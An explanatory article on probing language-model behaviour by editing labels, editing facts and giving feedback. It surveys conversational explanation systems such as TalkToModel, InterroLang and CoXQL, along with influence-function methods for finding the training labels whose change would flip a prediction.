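# Editing labels, editing knowledge and giving feedback as ways to probe a language model's behaviour

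## Probing a language model by changing something

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers don't write a model's rules themselves. They specify a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights, and no one can explain in detail how the resulting model works.

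To find out why a model gave some output, a person can read an explanation of it or change something and see whether the output changes too. Researchers have proposed or tried several such changes: editing the label of an example (label editing), editing a fact that the model asserts (knowledge editing), and correcting or challenging the model's answer in conversation (user feedback). Any of these can be part of an explanation session, in which a person repeatedly gives a system questions and requests about how a model behaves.

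### Labels and layers

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of labels. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one that sorts tweets into "offensive" and "non-offensive". Its data came from OLID, a collection of 14,100 tweets, each with a label that the dataset records as correct, called the gold label. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions on example texts mostly match their gold labels. On 2,648 tweets used for checking, the classifier agreed with the gold label 81.42% of the time, which leaves nearly 500 disagreements. In some of these the gold label may be wrong, since the people who label tweets make mistakes too.

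A general language model can do the same job if someone puts the question in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. *Policy Over Purpose*, a 2026 paper on content moderation, does this with slurs that a community has reclaimed. Its basic prompt instructs the model to label each use "reclaimed" or "derogatory" and briefly explain why.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of the input text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each word position is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling:

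$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, moves information between word positions. The feed-forward block, MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts, so several knowledge-editing methods rewrite their matrices.

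### Reading an explanation, and making a change

InterroLang is a conversational system that turns a user's plain-language requests into explanation methods, runs them on a model, and reports the results in dialogue. For one abusive tweet about a woman, its sample answers list "fat", "ugly" and "liar" as the most important words and give body-shaming insults as the reason for the label. Both answers sound right, but a separate language model writes the reasons in InterroLang, based on the tweet and the label. Such a reason could be sensible even if the classifier had reacted to something else in the tweet.

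Highlighted words are more closely tied to the classifier, because the software computes them from the classifier's own numbers. But Barez and colleagues point out that highlights show which parts of an input matter without showing how the model uses them. They add that different highlighting methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction, and that some methods have proved insensitive to the model's weights.

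An intervention asks for a different kind of evidence. The experimenter changes one thing, holds everything else fixed and compares the outputs. If the probability of "offensive" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and only one thing differed, that thing made the difference, at least for this input. (The boundary with highlighting is blurry. MExGen, the highlighting tool that Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used, finds influential passages by altering parts of the input.)

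The message "My drag family threw so much shade at brunch and I loved it" is friendly, but a classifier may well mark it as offensive. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless and ran two toxicity classifiers on them. One flagged 7.81% of the sentences and the other 31.16%, and "throw shade" and "drag family" were among the terms that received high toxicity scores. When slang gives an old word a new meaning, Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers respond to the word's conventional meaning, a hypothesis that an intervention could test.

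Suppose, then, that a language model does the classifying and gets this message wrong, and that the dataset also records it as offensive.

- *Edit its label.* A person changes the gold label to "not offensive". The model's answer stays exactly as it was, although it now counts as an error. If someone retrains the model with the corrected label and the answer flips, the old label may have been part of the cause. Two training runs on identical data can differ a little anyway, so a single flip is thin evidence.
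- *Edit a fact.* Asked what throwing shade is, the model answers "a form of abuse". An editing method rewrites some weights so that it answers "a form of banter". The experimenter then submits the message again.
- *Tell the model it is wrong.* The user replies that the message is affectionate. The model may well switch its answer. It might have done so because of the new information, or because it tends to give way when users object, and one way to tell is to object to some correct answers as well.

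Holding everything else fixed is difficult. *Policy Over Purpose* uses a second, "steered" prompt for its slur task, which casts the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a moderation assistant, defines both labels, and tells the model to assume that the writer belongs to the community in question. If the two prompts produce different answers, the prompt matters, but we can't tell which of these changes caused the difference. Answers to the same prompt can also vary between runs, because many systems pick their words partly at random. Comparing probabilities, or the results of many runs, deals with this problem.

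### Where a change can land

The same complaint about the same message can lead to a change in any of five places.

| What changes | In the example | Does the model itself change? |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's record | Someone corrects the gold label | No; only the model's score against the record moves |
| The training data | The corrected label goes into the training set | Only once someone trains the model on it |
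| The prompt | The user adds a definition, or objects to the answer | No; the effect lasts while the text stays in the prompt |
| The weights | An editing method rewrites what the model says about the phrase | Yes |
| An external memory | Someone adds the phrase to a glossary that the system searches before answering | No; the entry matters only when the system retrieves it |

A model changes only when its weights change, and training data matters because training changes the weights. In a conversation, "I have updated the label" can make it seem that the model has changed. Correcting one gold label among the 2,648 tweets used to check the classifier would change its measured accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points but would not change its behaviour. *CoXQL* (2024), a dataset of requests to conversational explanation systems, accordingly lists the command that changes a gold label separately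 from the one that retrains the model.

A prompt can imitate a weight edit quite closely. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the weights frozen and adds sentences to the prompt. One states that the official language of Brazil is Spanish, another rephrases the claim, and a third states that Canada's is still English, so that the change does not affect other facts. The model may answer like one with edited weights while those sentences are present, but the old answer returns when they are removed.

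External memory often also works through the prompt, since the system looks up a note and pastes it in. Other designs store material in forms closer to the model's internals. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions hidden states and knowledge graphs alongside plain text. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends external memory for facts that must be current or traceable to a source, weight edits for small and unambiguous corrections, and further training for broad material that changes slowly.

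That advice is about maintenance, but where a change is made also affects what someone can learn about the model. Changing the prompt shows how the same model responds to different information, while changing the weights produces a second model that may differ from the original in more ways than the editor intended. The edited model's response to the brunch message is therefore evidence about the original only to the extent that the edit changed just what it was meant to change.

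### Repair and insight

The company that runs the classifier wants the message to go through, while a researcher wants to know why it didn't. A change that achieves one aim fails to achieve the other more often than one might expect.

The clearest demonstration comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, and used causal tracing to estimate where in the model each fact was stored. Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise, restores the model's internal states one place at a time, and looks for the restorations that bring the right answer back. Then they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer instead, trying the edit at different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability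 it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. As repairs (or deliberate damage, which is technically the same job) the edits were excellent. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

Edits did not work better at the layers that tracing picked out, as they should have if a fact has to be edited where it is stored. The correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. So a successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

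An edit can also change the model's definition of a phrase without changing the label. Suppose that after the edit to "throwing shade", the model defines the phrase as "banter" however the question is worded, but still labels the brunch message offensive. The repair has failed, but it shows that the model's stated definition of a phrase does not by itself determine how it labels a message containing that phrase. The researcher could then replace "threw so much shade" with "told so many jokes" in the message. If the label changes, the phrase affects the label even though its stated meaning does not.

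Failures of this kind are hard to interpret, because an edit that reached the relevant parts of the model and made no difference looks the same from outside as one that never reached them. The edit may have changed only the part that answers direct questions about the phrase. Other parts may instead have made up for the altered one, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues give this effect as one reason why finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

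### Measuring insight

Insight into a model has to be measured, because a person can enjoy using a tool without learning how the model works. The usual measure is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In the related counterfactual test, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Both tests assume that someone who has learned how a model works should be able to predict what it will do.

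*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes how to run such a test properly. In its forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the output on the same new inputs again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. Hase and Bansal also chose the test inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Otherwise, participants could score well without understanding the model. The tweet classifier above is right 81% of the time, so a participant who knows nothing about it but can recognise offensive tweets would predict its output correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% on a balanced set.

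The same design would work for studying an edit. One group would see the model's outputs before and after the edit, another would see its outputs for the same messages without the edit, and both would predict its answers to new messages.

Of the five explanation methods Hase and Bansal tried, none clearly improved people's predictions across both kinds of test when the model classified text, though the samples were small and the estimates imprecise. Hong and Roth ran a counterfactual test on 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions, with another language model as the predictor instead of people. Showing the predictor the most influential words barely improved its accuracy. A reason the original model wrote after answering added 3 to 4 percentage points, the single most influential sentence added 10 to 17, and the original model's step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24.

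Even that last figure should be discounted, because Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama and by 18.2 points on average in predicting other models. Much of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage and the question, with a smaller part specific to Llama. These figures also don't show whether people would gain as much as the predictor did.

People's reports of whether they understand a model are a poor guide to how well they can predict it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier would sort curves, with highlights meant to mark the part of the curve that decided each case. They shifted the highlights by controlled amounts, so that one group saw fully correct highlights and another saw highlights that overlapped the deciding part by only 55%. Average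 accuracy was 69% with correct highlights and 52.5% with the worst ones; guessing would give 50%. Of the people shown the worst highlights, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, against 59% of those shown correct ones. People's ratings of their understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. Users ordinarily cannot check whether highlights are correct, so they cannot tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

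People can also rate their understanding about the same even when their performance differs widely. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had people pick the best of three image classifiers from explanations alone. Before any further help, 38% of one group chose correctly, compared with 82% of another group that saw a different style of explanation, yet the groups rated their own understanding at 4.03 and 4.17 out of 7, respectively. Psychologists call the general tendency to overrate one's grasp of a system the illusion of explanatory depth. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that making explanations interactive does not guarantee understanding. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that 24 wanted some form of interactive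 dialogue, which is good evidence of what they would like to use.

People can evidently do well at forward simulation while holding a false theory of the model. Among the participants who saw fully correct highlights, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the classifier's decisions. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 what pattern the classifier relied on, 12 named it, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have known more than they could put into words, but it is still worth asking people for their theory as well as their predictions.

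## CoXQL and the editing commands of conversational explanation systems

Editing a label, retraining a model or rewriting a fact usually takes some programming. A conversational explanation system could let people do these things by asking in plain language. Since 2024, researchers have published lists of commands for such systems that include these operations. The lists grew out of three earlier systems, TalkToModel, InterroLang and LLMCheckup, none of which could edit a gold label or a fact.

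### TalkToModel: from a question to a command

TalkToModel explains models that make predictions from tables of data. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on a model that predicts diabetes from measurements such as age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI). A user might ask what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their BMI were 10 points higher.

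1. *Parsing.* A language model translates the question into a command in a small language resembling SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The command here selects patients by age, raises their BMI and requests predictions.
2. *Execution.* A program runs the command on the data and the diabetes model.
3. *Reply.* The software inserts the results into a prewritten template. In this case the share of patients for whom the model predicts diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

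A language model writing commands freely will sometimes write one that the program can't run. TalkToModel prevents this with guided decoding. As the language model writes a command piece by piece, the software gives zero probability to any piece that would break the grammar. The finished command always runs, but it may still be the wrong one. On three sets of test questions, the best parser produced exactly the right command 63.5%, 66.4% and 76.8% of the time.

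The command that raised BMI, `change`, is an intervention on the model's input. It leaves the recorded diagnoses and the model alone. TalkToModel also intervenes on inputs behind the scenes, to choose between methods that rank the features by importance. It adds random noise to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m) \right|$$

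Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for patient $x$, $\epsilon_n$ is one of $N$ random draws of noise, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that confines the noise to the chosen features. For each method, the system adds these scores for the top feature, the top two, and so on. It reports the method with the highest total unless the user asked for a particular one.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals each answered five questions with each tool. Of the questions they attempted, the healthcare workers got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. But these were questions the tools could answer directly, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. The study shows that people could get information out of the system, but it didn't test whether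 they could then predict what the model would do with a new patient.

### InterroLang and its forward-simulation study

InterroLang brought this design to models that work on text. Besides the tweet classifier, it covers a model that answers yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and another that sorts lines of everyday conversation into four types, such as questions and requests. Its best parser interpreted 79% to 84% of participants' requests exactly right. If a user says "this sample", the system looks up the last one they discussed, and it can ask for necessary details missing from a request.

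Feldhus and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, ten students tried the system and rated its replies. They rated summaries of the model's mistakes as helpful 69% of the time, written reasons for a prediction 62.5% of the time, and counterfactuals only 27% of the time. Counterfactuals are altered versions of a text that should change the model's prediction, and the system often failed to find one. Average satisfaction with the dialogues as a whole was between 2.5 and 3.1 out of 5, depending on the dataset.

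The second study used forward simulation with six participants, four of whom were authors of the paper. Each received nine randomly chosen texts, three from each dataset, without the model's predictions. They went through six kinds of explanation in random order and stopped whenever they felt ready to guess the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct guesses among those who saw it | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
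| Written reason | 94.7% | 68.4% |
| Most important words | 91.4% | 82.9% |
| Most important sentences | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Similar examples | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| Counterfactual | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial example (a small change meant to fool the model) | 84.0% | 56.0% |

Feldhus and colleagues concluded that people predict a model's output more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. The study is weak evidence for this because no group received only one explanation, or none. Participants took about four turns on average before guessing, which shows that they wanted more than one explanation, but not that the extra ones improved their guesses.

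The high scores are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Unlike Hase and Bansal, Feldhus and colleagues did not balance the models' right and wrong answers, so participants could often predict a model's answer without understanding the model. The written reasons may also have revealed the prediction, since the language model that wrote them had been given it. For example, a reason that mentions "insults related to body shaming" makes the prediction easy to guess.

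The figures are also weak evidence about which kind of explanation works best. The scores may rest on few guesses, since 18 correct out of 19 would give 94.7% and 17 out of 20 would give 85%. Most guesses followed several explanations, so the same guess counts in several rows of the table.

InterroLang's users could enter their own texts, but they couldn't modify the dataset or compare two models directly, and an experiment with edited labels needs both.

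### LLMCheckup: one model for every job

InterroLang used separate models to parse requests, make predictions and write reasons. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) used the language model under study for all three tasks. If a user asks why the model gave its answer to question 26, the model translates the request into the command `filter id 26 and rationalize`, then writes the reason.

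LLMCheckup also introduced a two-step parsing method. The model first picks an operation from the full list, then receives a second prompt with worked examples of that operation and fills in the details. On 119 test requests, this raised the largest model's accuracy from 67.2% with guided decoding to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues did not run a user study.

LLMCheckup lets users rewrite the prompt for the model's task and see the effect, but it has no command for changing labels or weights. Adding one for weights would create a problem, because the edited model would also parse requests and write explanations. If its explanations changed after an edit, the user couldn't tell whether the edit had changed how the model reaches its answers or only how it explains them. Keeping an unedited copy for parsing would at least ensure that the system interpreted requests the same way before and after the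 edit.

### Three commands that modify something

*CoXQL* is a dataset for training and testing parsers. It has 1,179 requests paired with the correct commands, and a further 112 for testing. Its 31 operations come mostly from the three earlier systems, but *CoXQL* adds three that modify the data or the model:

- `editlabel` changes the gold label of one example.
- `learn` retrains the model, or trains it further, on one example.
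- `unlearn` removes one example from what the model has learned.

No existing system had implemented any of the three when the dataset came out in 2024. *CoXQL* points to explanatory debugging, in which people fix a model by correcting its explanations, as a way to implement them, and to XMD, a system of that kind. Wang and colleagues had described XMD as limited to small models that are quick to retrain, so it offers little guidance for a large language model. None of the dataset's 31 operations edits a fact.

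The definition of `editlabel` is incomplete because the command has no slot for the new label. The correct command for the sample request "Edit the label of id 2894 to the specified label" is `filter id 2894 and editlabel`. With two possible labels, a system could switch to the other one. The conversation classifier has four, so the system would have to ask for the new label even if the user had already named it.

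`learn` is less specific, since the command doesn't set how much training to do or what other data to train on. For example, a user might correct the gold label of the message about the drag brunch, which the classifier marks as offensive, and then ask the system to learn from it.

If the system repeatedly trains the existing model on that message, the model will almost certainly classify it as harmless, whatever caused the original answer, so the message itself becomes a poor test. The user would learn more from testing other messages that contain "threw shade" and insults that the model should still detect.

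If the system instead retrains the model from scratch on the corrected data, comparing the two models shows whether the old label contributed to the mistake. This is a better experiment, but retraining a large model takes far too long for a chat. Influence functions can estimate the result without retraining. The experiment also works only if the message was in the original training data. InterroLang lets users browse the tweets it uses to measure the classifier's accuracy, and training on one of those would make the accuracy figure misleading.

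`unlearn` is similarly ambiguous. *CoXQL* describes it as further training without the chosen example, but training further on the other examples doesn't necessarily remove the effects of the chosen one. The baseline for comparison is a model that never saw the example, which again requires retraining from scratch.

### What happens to the accuracy score

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's prediction matches the gold label:

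$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The model $f$ has weights $\theta$, and $y_i$ is the gold label of text $x_i$. The bracketed term is 1 if the model's prediction matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. `editlabel` changes one $y_i$, while `learn` and `unlearn` change $\theta$.

Suppose a classifier's predictions match the gold labels on 80 tweets out of 100. The user asks to see the 20 mistakes, decides that one of the gold labels is wrong, and changes it to match the model's prediction. Accuracy is now 81%, although the model's predictions have not changed. The user could raise accuracy to 100% by changing the other 19 labels too.

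If the user now asks the model to learn from the corrected tweet, the weights will change but the prediction for that tweet probably won't. The model already predicted the new label, so training on it mostly makes the model more confident.

The user can change a prediction this way only if the tweet's gold label is wrong and the model predicts that same label, as with the brunch message.

| Step | Correcting one of the 20 mistakes | Correcting the brunch message |
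|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 80% |
| After `editlabel` | 81% | 79% |
| After `learn` | 81%, with the same prediction | 80%, with a new prediction |

The last row assumes that training affects no other prediction, which the user would have to check. Someone who watched only the score would see it improve in the case where the model's answers stay the same, and return to its starting value in the case where one answer changes.

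A better record of the experiment would be the model's probabilities for the message and for a set of other messages, before and after training. *CoXQL* has an operation that reports such probabilities. It has no operations for saving the original model, returning to it or comparing it with the new one, so a system that implemented `learn` would have to add them.

### How well parsers recognise the commands

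*CoXQL* tested seven language models as parsers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did best, parsing 93.81% of commands exactly right. It used the two-step method from LLMCheckup, with an added check that each command fits the template for its operation.

For the three modification commands, *CoXQL* reports F1, a score that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. Across the seven models, F1 ranged from 36% to 73% with guided decoding and from 91% to 100% with the two-step method and template checks.

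These last figures are not conclusive. Every modification score is a multiple of one eleventh, so the test set probably contains only about eleven such requests, and a single error lowers a score by nine points. The commands are also unusually easy, because the parser only has to find the operation and the example's number. The models did much worse on commands with more details. *CoXQL* shows their attempts at "Top 3 important features for id 3!", which none of them parsed exactly right with any method. If `editlabel` had a slot for the new label, its scores might well fall.

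Mistakes also matter more with these commands. Misreading a request to show an example loses the user a turn, but misreading a request as `unlearn` changes the model, so every later answer in the session comes from a model the user didn't mean to create. It would be sensible to show the user the command and ask for confirmation before running it.

### Editing commands since CoXQL

Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025) released the Compass dataset in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, a follow-up to *CoXQL*. The dataset contains requests, in five languages, in which users supply their own texts. Eight of its 11 operations come from *CoXQL*. The other three are `edit_label`, `knowledge_edit` and `feedback`, which no conversational explanation system had implemented.

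Wang and colleagues write that these operations give users deeper insight into how a model behaves, but they didn't test this. Their experiments measured how well language models recognise the requested operation and pick out the text the user supplied. Each entry in Compass contains the request, the supplied text and the name of the operation, with no separate field for a new label or a new fact.

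Later systems have made conversation easier without adding these commands. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that can display a model's attention and internal activity, search the research literature and test for bias, but can't edit the model.

*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) drops the command language and gives a language model plain descriptions of 11 functions to choose from. The model looks for any missing details earlier in the conversation, asks the user if it can't find them, then calls the function and writes the reply in its own words.

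One of their examples shows how a conversational system can change the wrong input. A user of TalkToModel asks what the diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" The system keeps glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and reports that the patient is likely to have diabetes. When SimXAI manages the conversation, the system sets glucose to 105 and the model predicts no diabetes. The user could have caught TalkToModel's error because its reply stated the values it had used.

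Nguyen and colleagues had 30 people use TalkToModel in its original form and with SimXAI handling the conversation. Both versions used the same diabetes model and explanation methods. Participants answered 59.0% of questions correctly with the original and 92.1% with SimXAI, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable. If those questions count as wrong, the figures are 53.3% and 84.1%. Participants also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with SimXAI.

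The 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that healthcare workers achieved with TalkToModel in the earlier study, which used the same diabetes data. The participants and questions were different, and some questions now required a follow-up like the one about glucose. Such scores evidently depend a good deal on what the researchers ask. As in the earlier study, the system could look up or calculate most of the answers, so the gain is in getting answers from the tool rather than in forward simulation.

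When a language model writes the replies, it can misstate what the function returned. In two tests, 93.6% and 91.5% of SimXAI's replies were faithful to the function's output. In a session with editing commands, an unfaithful reply could report a change that never happened.

SimXAI has no such commands yet. One of its 11 functions shows how a prediction changes when the input does, but none edits a label, a fact or the model. Adding one would take little work on the conversational side, where a developer only has to describe the function, but writing the function itself is harder.

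*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) edits facts in a language model on request. When a user types "Change the President of the USA to Biden", a small language model turns the sentence into the triple (USA, President, Biden). A second component checks the triple against a knowledge graph, a database of such triples, and a third applies the edit to both the graph and the model being edited. OneEdit stores each edit's change to the weights, so it can later undo the edit by subtracting that change. *CoXQL* has no command for undoing an edit, though anyone comparing a model before and after an edit would want one.

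OneEdit is meant to keep a model's knowledge up to date and offers no explanations. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lets people explore the effects of an edit, but through a graphical interface. As of December 2026, no published conversational explanation system appears to offer label or knowledge editing as a working command.

Connecting OneEdit to an explanation system would not be quite enough, because OneEdit changes more facts than the user asks it to. Editing one fact often leaves related answers out of date. For example, a model that now names Biden as president may still name Melania Trump as First Lady. OneEdit therefore looks up related facts in its graph and edits those too, up to eight in the main experiments. This is useful for maintenance, but it would spoil an experiment on how the model connects facts. If the edited model named Jill Biden as First Lady, the user couldn't tell whether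 the model had inferred this from the new president or OneEdit had added it directly.

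## Changing labels in the training data and in the prompt

A system that implemented `editlabel` and `learn` would let a user test whether a particular label caused a prediction. But a training set can hold thousands of labels, and the user may not know which one to change. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) start with a prediction the user objects to and look for the smallest set of training labels that would have reversed it if changed before training.

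Retraining the model for every possible set of label changes would take far too long, since a thousand training examples already make almost 500,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues instead use an influence function, which estimates from the trained model how its weights would differ if some labels had been different.

### Estimating the effect of a changed label

Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the average loss on $N$ examples, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small:

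$$R(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives a high probability to the label $y_i$. At the best weights, $\hat w$, the gradient of $R$ (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero.

Now change the labels in a set $S$ from $y_i$ to $y_i'$. For each of these examples, the loss on the old label drops out of the sum and the loss on the new label takes its place. At the new best weights, $\hat w_S$, the gradient of this new total is zero:

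$$\nabla R(\hat w_S) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\left[\nabla L(x_i, y_i', \hat w_S) - \nabla L(x_i, y_i, \hat w_S)\right] = 0$$

Finding $\hat w_S$ exactly requires retraining, but two approximations avoid it. If the weights move only a little, by $\Delta w$, the gradient of $R$ goes from zero to about $H \Delta w$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change. The terms in brackets also change little, so we can compute them at the old weights. Solving for $\Delta w$ gives

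$$\Delta w \approx -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S}\left[\nabla L(x_i, y_i', \hat w) - \nabla L(x_i, y_i, \hat w)\right]$$

(The published paper omits the minus sign.)

The formula becomes very simple for logistic regression, the model that Yang and colleagues tested. Logistic regression adds up the weights of a text's features and converts the total into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$. The gradient of its loss is $(p - y)x$, where $y$ is 1 or 0. The difference in brackets is therefore

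$$(p - y')x - (p - y)x = (y - y')x$$

This is $+x$ if the label goes from 1 to 0 and $-x$ if it goes from 0 to 1. The probability for a new text $x_t$ then changes by about $p_t(1 - p_t)\, x_t \cdot \Delta w$.

A small case is easy to work by hand. Suppose a classifier looks only at whether a message contains "shade" and whether it contains "loved", and that its training set has 20 messages:

- Five contain "shade" but not "loved". Four of them have the label "offensive".
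- Fifteen contain "loved" but not "shade". Five of them have the label "offensive".

Without the penalty term, training matches these proportions exactly. The odds of "offensive" are 4 to 1 for "shade" and 1 to 2 for "loved", and the weights are the logarithms of these odds, 1.39 and −0.69. Adding weights multiplies odds, so the message about the drag brunch, which contains both words, has odds of 2 to 1. The classifier gives "offensive" a probability of 0.67 and flags the message.

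Now change one of the four offensive "shade" labels to "not offensive". No training message contains both words, so we can treat the two weights separately. The entry of $H$ for "shade" is $5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 20 = 0.04$, which gives

$$\Delta w = -\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{0.04} \times 1 = -1.25, \qquad \Delta p_t \approx 0.67 \times 0.33 \times (-1.25) \approx -0.28$$

The estimated probability is 0.39, so the message should now pass. Retraining confirms this. With three of the five "shade" messages now labelled offensive, the odds for the brunch message fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43. The estimate overstated the drop but correctly predicted that changing one label would be enough for the message to pass.

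### Searching for the smallest set

The search algorithm estimates this effect for every training example and ranks the examples by how far relabelling them would push the prediction in the desired direction. It then adds up the effects from the top of the list until they are large enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. In the small case above, each offensive "shade" label has an effect of −0.28 and each offensive "loved" label has an effect of −0.07, so the algorithm selects one "shade" label and stops. If it reaches the end of the list without crossing the threshold, it reports that it found no set.

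If the effects add up, taking the largest first gives the smallest possible set. They add up exactly in the approximation but not in a retrained model, so "minimal" here means minimal according to the estimate. The search took at most 0.3 seconds per prediction on a laptop processor.

Yang and colleagues ran the algorithm on loan records and four collections of text. For each set it found, they changed the labels, retrained the model and checked whether the prediction flipped.

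| Data | Training examples | Predictions with a set | Predictions that flipped after retraining | Share of sets that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 61% | 49% | 80% |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 77% | 40% | 52% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

For the texts, these models used word counts as features. Yang and colleagues also trained logistic regression on text vectors from BERT, an older language model, and the share of flipped predictions stayed within seven points of the figures above.

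The claim in the paper's abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can "always" flip a prediction is too strong. The algorithm found no set of examples to relabel for 39% of the loan predictions, and almost half of the sets it found for essays failed when tested. The sets were usually small, though, averaging 67 loans (0.3% of the training set), 49 hate-speech posts (0.5%) and 139 movie reviews (2.0%) in a sample of predictions.

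### Removing examples instead

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) had earlier studied the same question for deletion. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, they looked for the smallest set of examples whose absence from training would have flipped a prediction. For a single example, this is the comparison that `unlearn` requires. `learn` is the reverse, and Yang, Pani and Zhang (2025) use the corresponding formula for adding examples in *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?*. Relabelling an example amounts to unlearning it with its old label and learning it with the new one.

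Removing an example from logistic regression moves the weights by about

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} (p - y)\,x$$

The step for removing an example is $|y - p|$ times the step for relabelling it, where $|y - p|$ is the gap between the label and the model's probability. The classifier above gave its "shade" messages a probability of 0.8, so removing one labelled offensive has a fifth of the effect of relabelling it. The estimate for the brunch message falls from 0.67 to 0.61, retraining gives 0.60, and the message stays blocked. Deleting an example that the model already fits well changes little, because the other examples support the same prediction.

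Removal sets are therefore much larger than relabelling sets. On the hate-speech data, the better of two removal algorithms had to remove 412 examples on average, compared with 49 for relabelling. On the loan data, it had to remove 440, compared with 67. This algorithm finds an initial set, estimates what the model's weights would be without it, recalculates the influences, and searches for a smaller set within the first.

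The removal estimates were more reliable, however. In the earlier paper, between 76% and 100% of the removal sets flipped the prediction after retraining, depending on the data and features, compared with 51% to 87% for relabelling. In the worked example, the estimate overstated the effect of relabelling and slightly understated the effect of removal, which may explain the difference. If that is typical, relabelling sets will often be a little too small to flip the prediction.

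### Finding mistakes and contesting predictions

Both papers suggest that people could use these sets to contest a decision. In one test of the relabelling method, Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1,000 posts in a hate-speech dataset. The trained model then flagged the harmless sentence "The people who can stop it are the ones who pay their wages." The algorithm found that changing the label of one training post, "Worker.", would have cleared the sentence. The researchers had mislabelled that post as hate, so anyone banned for the sentence would have strong grounds to contest the ban.

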